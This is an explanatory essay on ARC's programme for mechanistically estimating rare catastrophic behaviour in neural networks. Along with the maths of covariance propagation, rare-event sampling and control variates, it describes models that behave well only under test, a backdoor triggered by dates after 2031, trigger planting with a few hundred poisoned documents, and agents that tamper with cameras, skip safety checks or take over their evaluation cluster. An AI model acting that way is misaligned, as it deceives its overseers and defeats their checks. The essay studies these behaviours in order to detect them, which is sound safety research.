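If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it outputs "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election, the economic and political conditions behind it, and earlier causes all the way back to the Big Bang. None of that history is inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 can treat it as a brute fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

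If an estimator may leave some facts unexplained, we must specify which ones. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. If the estimator may also record this as a regularity rooted in the training data, it will predict nice behaviour on all such prompts just because the tests went well, without explaining the behaviour. A model that behaves nicely only during tests would get the same favourable estimate.

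In 2025, as Matolcsi understood it, ARC planned to score explanations with a loss function rather than draw a sharp line between facts about the data and facts about the model. An automated search would start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain, with a compute budget set as a percentage of the model's training compute. The scoring would have to let "Obama follows Barack" stand as something like an axiom, but reward the search for breaking "the AI is nice in tests" into claims such as "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice in tests helps it get power", if the AI really reasons that way. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for constructing such a score.

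The difficulty is clearest for facts that do have a deeper cause. A model might know and use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing any theory that connects them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation of its behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. But a search rewarded for this could use up its compute budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never knew, before it reached anything relevant to deception. One remedy is to explain only what the AI itself understands, but Matolcsi worried that this phrase has no definite meaning, and thought it nonsensical for the tiny networks that ARC was studying at the time.

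A commenter on the essay replied that ordinary training faces the same problem and solves it. Without explicit instructions, gradient descent leads a model to memorise "Barack Obama" but compress facts about falling fruit into a theory, because these trade-offs lower the loss. The commenter argued that an explanation trained in parallel would only need to use as axioms what the model uses as axioms. Intentional deception would not be one of them, because it is a product of the model's reasoning.

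Matolcsi objected that gradient descent allocates capacity to what improves performance, whereas explaining a hidden scheme doesn't improve the model's performance and need not make the overall account simpler. The search would have to explain scheming reliably while ignoring countless other things that are just as irrelevant to performance. I doubt that the parallel with ordinary training, at least in its 2025 form, survives this objection.

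Many models also depend on things outside themselves. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to cover why the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, the explanation has to cover what is on the web, and if it talks to people, the explanation has to cover something about human nature. The weights contain only part of this information. ARC answered that the explanation should include as much information about the outside world as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with explaining the model's actual success rate, rather than the rate the model predicts.

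Explaining events by agents' purposes raises a similar problem. We expect food in the shop tomorrow because the staff are fairly competent and their job is to stock the shelves. In a world full of agents, there is no other concise way to explain such things. But if an AI's job is to guard a diamond, and we explain the diamond's appearance on camera by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show it, the explanation fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

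### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied under the essay in 2026, after returning to lead ARC, and granted that the worry was partly justified. ARC had imagined treating some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities with no explanation. Christiano calls this scary in retrospect, because anyone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact has little reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" as one too.

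ARC has since dropped the idea of separating facts about the data from facts about the model. It now expects an estimator to explain everything in a purely computational system. Christiano gives the example of a model that is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. The estimator should derive that figure mechanistically, and more accurately than someone could by playing many games.

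A mechanistic estimator may use observation only to learn facts about an unknown input distribution. It then derives the model's behaviour from those facts and the weights. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 90% of the time in real text. The estimator has to learn this by counting. It can then work out from the weights that the model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and conclude that this prediction is right 90% of the time. Similarly, counting shows how often prompts ask for nice behaviour, but the weights determine how the model responds.

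Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs to limit explanations. The explanation covers the structure that the model learned in training, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computing time. ARC still has to choose which facts to learn about the data, and it would like to model roughly the same ones as the AI does. On this view, the estimator can take both falling apples and the orbiting Moon as observed facts. It would need Newton's theory only if predicting the data well required it.

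The new position is easier to refute, because ARC cannot excuse a failure to explain a chess network by calling the network's behaviour an empirical regularity. The evidence so far is mixed. ARC more or less understands the smallest of the purely computational networks in AlgZoo, but it had not derived the accuracy of the 432-weight network when it published the collection.

For outside tools, Christiano would include facts about the environment such as "when I type a mathematical expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". But a calculator also performs a computation. If the estimator has the calculator's code, the new position seems to require deriving the calculator's accuracy from that code, whereas if the calculator is a sealed device, the estimator can only learn from its answers. The boundary between explained and learned facts would then depend on which parts of the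 world someone has supplied as code. Christiano does not discuss this consequence.

This matters little for a calculator, but the sealed device could be another AI. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI built another AI, we would not know whether the new system was aligned, and adds that the AI that built it would not know either. ARC promises only to offer automated researchers the same alignment techniques it offers human ones.

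Matolcsi, the critic Christiano was replying to, thanked him for the update but was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

### Data resampled until the model behaves

Christiano considers a distribution that would undermine the separation between facts about the data and facts about the model. It draws inputs at random and redraws whenever the model M isn't nice on the input. M is nice on every input in this distribution, so its niceness would count as a fact about the data. Christiano answers that ARC wants the learned facts to be as simple as possible. A tiny set of parameters can represent "Obama follows Barack", but "M always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as M itself, and no Bayesian or machine-learning system would adopt a hypothesis like that.

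We can check this by counting bits. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs on which M is not nice. Any input on which M is nice is 1/(1 − p) times as probable under the resampled distribution as under the ordinary one. After T inputs, all of them nice, the evidence for resampling is

T · log₂(1/(1 − p)) ≈ 1.44 · p · T bits.

If p is one in a million and there are a billion inputs, this comes to about 1,440 bits. A learner that weighs evidence against length would adopt the resampling hypothesis only if it took fewer than 1,440 extra bits to write down. Writing out a model with a trillion parameters takes at least a trillion bits, so Christiano is right.

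However, simplicity excludes the resampling hypothesis only if the learner has to describe the data without mentioning M, a condition that Christiano does not state. The estimator already has M's weights. If the learner may refer to them, it can describe the resampled distribution as "inputs on which M is nice", which might take 200 bits given a short test for niceness. The evidence would then favour resampling.

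Even then, a simple fact can exclude the same inputs. Hilton's model behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032 or later. The statement "no input comes from after 2031" takes perhaps 20 bits to express, doesn't mention the model, and is true of all the data anyone has today. A preference for simplicity gives no reason to reject it, and an estimator that accepts it will report no misbehaviour.

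This is still much better than recording "M is nice" as a brute fact. Someone who suspects that the inputs will change can apply the same estimator to inputs from 2032, and a good mechanistic analysis will find the branch in the weights. An estimator that had only recorded M's niceness would still be wrong about those inputs. So the preference for simplicity can keep M's behaviour out of the description of the data, but it can't ensure that the description is right about inputs nobody has seen.

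Christiano also concedes that some data has no simple description. If someone chooses a function f at random and generates pairs (x, f(x)), nothing shorter than f explains the answers. For 20-bit inputs and yes-or-no answers, f is a table of about a million bits, and a model that memorised it would contain the same million bits, with no smaller set of facts to separate out. This does not trouble Christiano, because misalignment requires a model that does interesting internal work, such as planning or inference. For those models, ARC expects the facts about the data to be smaller than the model, but it has not yet tested this.

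### Replacing the data with a generator

Another approach uses a generator g, which turns random noise z into realistic inputs g(z). Every question about the inputs then becomes a question about a computation.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives the example of two sensors, A and B, that each fire on perhaps 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps, but scientists observe this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a generative model that turns a random string of bits into a sequence of sensor readings. The pattern's frequency is now a property of that model, namely the share of random strings that produce it, and one can look for the reason for the excess in the model's weights.

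If a second network C detects catastrophes, the whole safety question can be stated formally: for what share of z does C detect a catastrophe when M receives g(z)? A commenter on Matolcsi's essay asked whether this would avoid the problem of empirical regularities. Matolcsi saw the appeal but doubted that it would help much.

- An agent that searches the web or talks to people depends on things that no formal statement covers.
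- ARC has to start building its explanation during pre-training, when the model learns to predict real text. Matolcsi asked what formal statement the explanation could be about at that stage.
- Explaining why g writes what it writes could waste a lot of effort, because M does not need to understand the deep causes behind its inputs.

The commenter disputed only the last point, arguing that explaining g should add little to the work of training it. The two agreed that the underlying problem was having to explain a network trained on real data at all.

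One ARC researcher initially hoped to explain neural networks while mostly setting empirical regularities aside. After talking with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, because any model with potential alignment problems will have been trained on empirical data. The one possible exception was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution, but the researcher did not find it especially compelling.

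Under Christiano's later division, the estimator has to explain why "Obama" follows "Barack" in g's output, because g is a computation. To do so, it only has to trace the pairing to g's weights, without reference to the 2008 election. The brute fact is now in the values of those weights, which the estimator takes as given.

Winer's reason for trusting nature does not apply to g, though neither Winer nor Christiano says so. Gradient descent optimised g to produce convincing data, and a network that can write plausible prompts for an advanced chatbot is itself a capable language model. Trusting samples from g therefore means giving an optimised network the trust that Winer gives only to nature.

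### Planted text and text written by models

Winer names data poisoning as the exception. Experiments in 2025 found that a few hundred planted documents can install a hidden trigger in a language model, and that larger models do not need many more. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents containing a trigger phrase in a collection of a billion. An accurate count would find the phrase in one document in four million. But the attacker also chooses how often to use the phrase after the model is deployed. If it appears in 1% of messages, it is 40,000 times as common there as in the training data.

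A preference for simple facts does not protect against poisoned data. "This phrase comes before harmful code" is about as simple as "Obama follows Barack", and it is equally true of the poisoned collection. Analysing the model can still help, because the trigger's effect is in the weights however rare the phrase is. But the problem shows up only if the estimator uses a separate measure of harm. A model that writes harmful code after the phrase has low prediction loss on the poisoned text, because it is predicting that text correctly. Winer does not discuss this in the footnote.

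Text written by language models is a less obvious exception. It comes from a network, not from nature, and gradient descent has optimised that network to look good, just as Winer says it has optimised the model under study. Other experiments in 2025 found that one model can pass a trait to another through text with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers, if both started from the same base model. Someone who learned the distribution of those lists from samples would probably see only numbers, and would have to find the trait in the second model's weights.

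If the estimator has access to the weights of the model that generated the text, Christiano's division suggests analysing that model too. If another company owns the model, the estimator can use only the text, and so must treat an optimised system as a black box. Neither Winer nor Christiano discusses this case.

Filtering can even produce Christiano's far-fetched distribution in practice. Developers often use a model's own performance to decide which examples to keep for further training. Suppose M misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, all on the same topic, and the developers drop all of those prompts. A distribution learned from the remaining prompts will contain almost nothing on that topic, so the estimated rate of misbehaviour will be close to zero. Users will still ask about the topic, however, and the actual rate will be one in 1,000. Learning the distribution from the unfiltered prompts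 avoids this error, but requires knowing that the filtering took place.

### When the model helps produce its own inputs

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. Its actions also influence what it sees next. We can still separate facts about the data from facts about the model in a board-game program such as AlphaZero, because the rules and the players determine every position.

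Outside such closed systems, the next input depends partly on the world and partly on the model. Suppose an agent that maintains software skips a safety check on 1% of its tasks. Half of those tasks end in an outage, and no other tasks do, so the outage rate is 0.5%. Further training then makes the agent skip the check on 20% of tasks, and the outage rate rises to 10%. An estimator that had learned the 0.5% rate as a fact about the world would be wrong by a factor of 20. It would get 10% if it had instead learned that half of skipped checks lead to an outage, and derived the skip rate from the weights.

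The estimator should learn from the samples how the world responds to each action, because overall frequencies already include the model's behaviour. No source on ARC's work states this, but it follows from separating facts about the data from facts about the model. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the samples cover only actions the model took. If an agent skips a check in 1% of tasks, 10,000 tasks provide about 100 examples of what happens afterwards. An agent that never skips the check during training provides none, so the estimator has to guess the consequences.

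An agent may also interfere with the records. Christiano's lectures discuss an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. Data from a system under an agent's control is partly evidence about the agent, and Winer's argument gives no reason to trust that data.

Readers of *Returning to ARC* asked what happens when a system's actions change the situations it will face later, and whether ARC's plan would work for AIs that keep learning after deployment. Christiano answered other questions in the discussion but not these. If an AI keeps learning, its weights change as well as its inputs, so an explanation completed at the end of training would gradually stop describing the model in use.

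## Fitting parameters to observed activations

An estimator that has an input distribution still has to work out what the network does with the inputs. In a network with many layers, one approach is to summarise each layer's activations in a list of numbers, then use that list to work out the next layer's. The list usually holds every unit's mean and every pair's covariance, which measures how far two units rise and fall together. (A unit's covariance with itself is its variance.) There are three ways to get these numbers for a layer:

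- Calculating: derive them from the weights and from the previous layer's means and covariances.
- Measuring: run the network on real inputs and record the activations.
- Simulating: draw random activations from a model of the previous layer, run them through the next layer's weights, and record the results.

Calculating, measuring and simulating all give a list in the same format, so the rest of the analysis can be the same. But only calculating obeys the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rule. Winer, of ARC, lists forbidden inferences that include an example of measuring and one of simulating.

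### Covariance propagation and its relatives

Covariance propagation is the standard way to calculate the list. It treats each layer's activations as jointly Gaussian, and Wu and colleagues set it out in steps like these:

1. Start with the inputs' mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. The weighted sums have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, which is exact for any distribution.
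3. Apply the activation function. Treat each sum as a Gaussian with the mean and variance from step 2, and calculate the mean and variance of the unit's output. For a ReLU there are exact formulas.
4. For each pair of different units, multiply their covariance from step 2 by the average slope of each unit's activation function. A ReLU's average slope is the probability that its input is positive.
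5. Repeat for each layer, and return the mean of the final output.

Suppose two sums have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. After the ReLU, each unit has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Each sum is positive half the time, so step 4 gives a covariance of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the output unit adds the two activations and squares the total, the estimated average output is the variance of the total plus its squared mean, or 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.15 + 0.798² ≈ 1.62. The true average is 1.68, because the exact covariance is 0.18. Step 4 keeps only the first term of an infinite series for the covariance, and adding the second term raises the estimate to 1.68.

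Covariance propagation is what Wu named a deduction-projection estimator. At each layer, the deduction step computes how the layer changes the current model of the activations. The result is usually too complicated to carry forward, so the projection step replaces it with the closest member of a simpler class, such as the Gaussians. Closeness is often defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes another. By this measure, the closest Gaussian is the one with the same mean and covariance as the result.

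This projection is a kind of fitting, but the estimator fits the Gaussian to a distribution it has calculated, not to observed activations.

Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants. Cumulant propagation also tracks higher-order cumulants, up to a chosen maximum order K. The higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. To propagate cumulants through an activation function, the estimator approximates the function with the polynomial expansion that fits best under a Gaussian.

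In a wide random network with n units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms of the series shrink quickly. A unit's variance does not shrink with n, so cutting its series short leaves an error that persists at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore handle cumulants with repeated units separately. When they removed this separate treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

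### What the wide-network result shows

Wu and colleagues draw their networks' weights independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The algorithm receives one set of weights and estimates that network's average output. The researchers average over weights only when they score the estimates.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/n^K and takes about n^(K+1) operations. From third order upwards, the cumulants have a compact factorised form that saves another factor of n. The factorised algorithm therefore reaches an error of 1/n³ in about n³ operations. Sampling needs n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ in total, which is n² times as many. This is the most favourable case for the algorithm, because a target slightly below 1/n³ requires K = 4. The speed-up that holds for every sufficiently small tolerance is a factor of n.

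This explains two of the theorem's conditions. The mean squared error must be of order 1/n² or smaller because the factorised form saves nothing below third order. For larger errors, the theorem shows only that the algorithm matches sampling. The tolerance also can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n, since K would then have to grow without limit. Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend from polynomial activation functions to others like the ReLU.

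The experiments used five random ReLU networks per setting and estimated the true values from 2^34 (about 17 billion) sampled inputs. At width 256, the factorised algorithms' advantage over sampling shrank with depth, from a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers to roughly 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of about 10 at most. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, which the researchers attribute to unoptimised code.

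With random weights, the high-order cumulants stay small because each sum in the next layer mixes many unrelated units and is therefore close to Gaussian, but they may not stay small after training.

Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using gradient descent on a calculated loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights became less random, or that a calculated loss may repeat the same bias at every step, whereas sampling noise tends to cancel out.

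### A unit that a hundred samples miss

Consider a unit that takes a standard Gaussian input x and outputs 1,000 times the excess of x over 4, or zero if there is no excess:

h = 1,000 · ReLU(x − 4).

The ReLU formula from the battery example gives a mean of 1,000 × (φ(4) − 4 × Φ(−4)), or about 0.007. A similar formula gives a variance of 3.09, so the standard deviation is about 1.8.

Measuring the unit on 100 real inputs will almost certainly give different numbers. The input exceeds 4 only about 3 times in 100,000, so in 99.7% of samples of 100 the unit outputs only zeros, and the fitted mean and variance are both 0. In the other 0.3%, usually one input exceeds 4. The unit outputs about 226 on average for such an input, which makes the fitted mean around 300 times too high. Measuring the mean to within 10% takes about six million inputs.

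Simulating inputs fails in the same way. The model of the previous layer is exactly right in this example, because x is a standard Gaussian, but 100 draws from that model are no more likely to exceed 4 than 100 real inputs are. The mistake is treating the unit as a black box when its weights were available.

A fitted variance of 0 also causes errors in later layers. The estimator will treat the unit as a constant, so it can't recover a value in the hundreds, however carefully it calculates everything downstream. Simulated draws take little compute, so someone could draw six million for this one unit, but they could only tell from the weights that it needs so many.

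The calculated mean and variance are correct, but a Gaussian with those values describes the unit badly. Under that Gaussian, the unit has a 4% chance of exceeding 3, but the true chance is 0.003%. The Gaussian also puts the chance of exceeding 100 at practically zero, when it is about 0.002%. An estimator would need higher cumulants, or the unit's exact formula, to describe its large values accurately.

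Wu and colleagues' tests on rare events give some idea of how much accuracy is lost in random networks by measuring cumulants instead of calculating them. They replaced the last activation function with a detector that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3. One baseline measured the mean and variance of that input on samples and computed the probability from a Gaussian. It did about as well as a Gaussian with a calculated mean and variance, because most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. A second baseline also measured the third cumulant and did better. Calculating the third cumulant did better still, with a computing budget equal to about 5,700 runs. Measuring the first two cumulants therefore lost little accuracy in these networks, but random weights are unlikely to produce a unit like h.

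Measuring can give the right answer where calculating fails badly. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of x and passes on both the answer and x. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1, and a hundred measurements would all show this. But a layer-by-layer estimator doesn't track how the first answer depends on x, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5.

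The mechanistic remedy is to notice that both layers do the same computation. The three-bit circuit has the same problem, but here it spans two layers. ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly for this reason.

### Fitting a layer without observing it

The 2024 post proposes modelling each layer with a distribution chosen for its good fit, but neither of its two main methods requires samples of real activations, so they are not precedents for fitting layers to samples.

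One method, covariance propagation, sets each layer's mean and covariance to those of the previous layer's Gaussian after it has passed through the weights and activation function. According to a footnote, these values can be exact for polynomials, and for a ReLU one can use a polynomial approximation or "estimate it numerically". If "numerically" includes random draws, which the footnote doesn't specify, that version is simulating. Random draws aren't necessary for a ReLU, however, because exact formulas exist for the means and variances, and the series in step 4 gives the covariances to any accuracy.

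The other method adapts sparse autoencoders, which researchers normally train on a layer's recorded activations to express them as sums of a few meaningful features. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objects that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the recordings probably contain none, so the autoencoder may not learn the features that matter. ARC instead models each layer's activations as a sum of features with independent random strengths. It then uses gradient descent to fit the next layer's features to the result of applying the weights to that sum, using a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that it can calculate without samples.

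This method could have thousands of fitted parameters and still satisfy the rule, because the quantity it minimises comes from the weights. It can still miss rare events because the divergence is an average. A "lethality" feature that hardly ever activates contributes almost nothing to it, so gradient descent may leave the feature out. ARC called finding a better measure one of the major open questions for the approach.

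Elsewhere the post is more permissive. It suggests running experiments to collect local data, then combining the results with the presumption of independence to estimate how often several features activate together. Extrapolating from those experiments would not be mechanistic under the rule Winer later stated.

### Fitting distributions to a language model's activations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did fit distributions to observed activations in the earlier experiments on small language models that Hilton described. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Hilton, gives the details. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers; transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next.

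Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words, with every token drawn independently. For each distribution, they chose 256 rare target tokens. Each method had a computing budget equal to about 2^16, or 65,536, runs. An event with a probability of one in ten million would appear in fewer than 1% of samples that size.

They called two of their methods activation extrapolation:

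- Gaussian logit difference records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each sampled input. It fits a Gaussian to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap closes.
- Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final internal activations and splits each into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then pairs every a with every b, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and returns the share of these that produce the target token.

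Suppose the target appears only when a and b both take unusual values, each with probability one in 10,000, and the two are independent. The target then has a probability of one in 100 million, so 65,536 runs would almost certainly miss it. But those runs should contain about 6.6 unusual values of a and 6.6 of b. Pairing every a with every b should therefore produce about 43 pairs in which both are unusual, out of 4.3 billion, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million.

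The other two methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of individual tokens that increase the target's score. The other took a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that matter together.

Quadratic logit decomposition did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. The Gaussian fit barely beat the best constant guess, which did about as well as plain sampling. Of the two importance samplers, the token-by-token method was better on the smaller models and the random walk was better on the larger ones.

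Wu and colleagues write that this study covered "both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods", without saying which were which. They compare their own algorithm to activation extrapolation, so they presumably count importance sampling as non-mechanistic. Under ARC's rule, though, none of the four methods is mechanistic. Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that a and b are independent, but it takes the values of both parts, and the covariances it uses to separate them, from sampled runs. It can pair sampled values in new combinations, but it cannot produce a value that was never sampled. If the target requires a value of a that occurs once in a million inputs, about 94% of sample sets will not contain it.

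Hilton concedes that the division between methods that look inside the model and those that don't is "a little bit arbitrary", since importance sampling uses gradients, which also depend on the model's internals. He hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers. Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last of these and treats every earlier layer as a black box.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still preferred activation extrapolation as a research direction. It gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value that nobody can feasibly reverse. Importance sampling cannot find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 1 in 2^256. This is a good argument for reasoning without examples, but a weaker one for fitting distributions to samples, because the estimate needs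 no samples.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events. Making two parts uncorrelated does not make them independent. For example, a standard Gaussian x and its square are uncorrelated, although x determines x². Language models' activations also take extreme values more often than Gaussians do.

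The alternative method fits a heavier-tailed distribution to the observed activations and samples from it in stages. A one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine successive one-in-ten events. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the simulated activations that come closest to producing the target, copies them, and changes the copies at random. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, this method beats the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition can do better because it tends to overestimate.

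Wu and Hilton's study used a scoring rule of this lopsided kind. If r is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, the penalty is r − ln r − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own scoring rule gives a finite penalty for an estimate of zero.

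The paper's estimator departs further from ARC's rule than quadratic logit decomposition does, because it fits a distribution to measured activations and then samples from that distribution. The paper acknowledges that its theoretical guarantee applies to the fitted distribution. If real activations behave differently in the tail, the staged sampling will accurately estimate the probability under the fitted distribution, but that probability will be wrong for the real activations.

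### Samples that suggest which correlations to calculate

Calculating every cumulant can take too much computation. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs of different units and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants. Neyman, of the Alignment Research Center, suggests that an explanation could list the covariances or third-order correlations worth tracking. The Alignment Research Center suspects that estimation for trained networks will require advice of this kind, updated at every training step.

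Someone could run the network on 10,000 inputs, list the pairs of units with the largest measured correlations, and then calculate the covariances of those pairs from the weights. This is legitimate because the measurements, like a random choice of pairs, determine only which covariances to calculate.

Pairs that look correlated only by chance do little harm. If all 256 units were unrelated, about two pairs would still show a correlation above 0.04 in absolute value. Calculating their covariances would give values near zero and waste only some computing time. An estimator that used the measured values instead would carry the noise into its answer.

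Missed leads are more serious. Suppose the layer contains two copies of the rare unit h that read the same input. They are perfectly correlated, but in about 73% of samples of 10,000 inputs, both output only zeros, so the pair is left off the list. The estimator then treats them as independent and gives their sum a variance of 6.2, when the true variance is 12.4.

That estimate is wrong, but it doesn't extrapolate from the samples, since the pair would have had the same default if nobody had run the network. It would be different if someone saw the zeros and set both units' variances to 0. The observed runs would then have replaced a value that follows from the weights. So the test for this use of samples is whether everything left off the list keeps the value it had before. (Choosing the list so that the final estimate agrees with a measured output would be matching, as it is for explanations.)

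### Sampling an integral with a known answer

Step 3 of covariance propagation requires the average of an activation function over a one-dimensional Gaussian. Wu and colleagues had exact formulas for ReLU, but for the smooth functions GELU and tanh they used Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which takes a weighted average of the function's values at fixed points, 100 in their case. They say in a footnote that quadrature is arguably not sample-free, and hence not mechanistic, and leave the question for future work.

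Quadrature draws a conclusion about a whole curve from a few points on it, and the function's structure justifies this. With m points, it gives the exact average of every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, which is 199 here. The formulas for GELU and tanh show that both functions are smooth enough for the error to shrink quickly as m grows. It therefore seems right to count this use as mechanistic.

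The same method applied to the unit h has no such support, because h has a sharp corner at 4. With seven or fewer points, every point lies below 4, so quadrature returns 0. With eight points it returns 0.016, more than twice the true mean. Quadrature involves no randomness, but it fails here in the same way as sampling the hundred random inputs.

Random draws for a simple integral are harder to judge. Taken literally, the rule forbids them, since it applies to any object. But Winer's example of sampling a derived object involves an extremely complicated one, and ARC's looser goal is to reach pieces too simple to hide anything. Simplicity alone does not make the draws safe, though, because h is a single ReLU, about as simple as a piece can be, and 99.7% of samples of 100 draws still miss it.

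The exact formulas for h show how many draws are enough. The average of N draws is typically off by 1.76/√N. With 100 draws that is 0.18, about 25 times the mean, so 100 draws are useless, but six million are enough for 10% accuracy. Sampling is then a slower way to calculate the same quantity, and replacing the draws with the formula would not change what the estimate assumes. Without an exact answer or an error bound from the unit's formula, an estimator that samples one unit at a time is simulating, and it can miss whatever the draws miss.

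## Estimates that combine analysis with random sampling

An estimator can deduce part of its answer from a network's structure and estimate the rest by sampling. Neyman, of the Alignment Research Center, describes a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model and its inputs shows that the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is (10^-6)³, or 10^-18. Ordinary sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one catastrophe, but about 3 million runs, a million per condition, are enough to estimate each condition's probability roughly.

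The analysis shows that the detector requires all three conditions and that they are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. But those probabilities are averages over sampled inputs, and ARC's rule forbids extrapolating from them to all inputs. Neyman adds that analyzing the individual conditions might give an even better estimate. Doing so would also make the whole estimate mechanistic.

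A million runs produce about one hit per condition, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude at best. Each condition has a 37% chance of never appearing, so about 75% of the time at least one sampled probability is zero, which makes the product zero. If every run tests all three conditions, 3 million runs give about three hits per condition, and the chance of a zero product falls to 14%. Estimating the product to within about 10% requires 300 hits per condition, or 300 million runs. Ordinary sampling would need 10^20 runs for the same accuracy.

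A mistake about independence would cause a far larger error. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Someone would probably notice this, because the same few inputs would meet all three conditions. A weaker overlap, like the one among Matolcsi's untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, could easily go unnoticed.

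If the conditions really are independent, though, a relative error in the estimated probability of one condition causes only the same relative error in the answer. Suppose the first condition has a second cause, which occurs on one input in 100 million and never appears in the sample. Leaving it out lowers the answer by about 1%. This holds only for the sampled distribution. If the first condition is that the year is after 2031, no sample of today's inputs will meet it.

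### Sampling only the remainder

Control variates are a standard statistical technique that also combines calculation and sampling. Suppose g is an approximation to the network f, and we can calculate its average, E[g], from the weights. Then

E[f] = E[g] + E[f − g],

so we can calculate the first term and sample only the remainder, f − g. With N runs the variance is Var(f − g)/N, which is small if g follows f closely.

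Scaling g by a constant β can reduce the variance further. The estimate becomes β·E[g] plus the sampled average of f − βg, which is right on average for any β chosen in advance. Its variance is

(Var f − 2β·Cov(f, g) + β²·Var g) / N.

The variance is smallest when β = Cov(f, g)/Var g, where it equals (1 − ρ²)·Var f/N and ρ is the correlation between f and g. If ρ is 0.99, then 1 − ρ² is about 0.02, and the method needs about 50 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. If ρ is 0.9, it needs only about 5 times fewer.

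Two functions can have a correlation of 0.99 and still differ greatly on rare inputs. Let g have a standard deviation of 7, and let f equal g except on one input in a million, unrelated to g, where f is larger by 1,000. The remainder, f − g, then has an average of 0.001 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between f and g is 0.99.

A single sample of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the exception. Every observed remainder is then 0, the estimate is exactly E[g], and the measured correlation is 1, so nothing in the sample suggests that an exception exists. In nearly all the other samples, one remainder is 1,000, so the estimated average remainder is 0.1, a hundred times too high. These errors cancel over many repetitions, and the mean squared error is 50 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, which matches the formula.

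The remainder is an object derived from the model, and averaging it over a sample assumes that unseen remainders resemble the seen ones. An estimator that follows ARC's rule could make the same 10,000 runs, count each observed remainder only for its own input, and leave the rest at a default of 0. Its squared error here would be about 10^-6, compared with 10^-4 for the control variate. But if g were slightly wrong on most inputs, so that the remainder averaged 0.1 with the same variance of 1, the control variate would be more accurate beyond about 100 runs.

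### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC tested how far analysis can replace sampling by holding a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The networks had random Gaussian weights, ReLU units and standard Gaussian inputs, like those Wu and colleagues studied. Entrants submitted algorithms that receive a network's weights and estimate the average value of each unit in its last layer.

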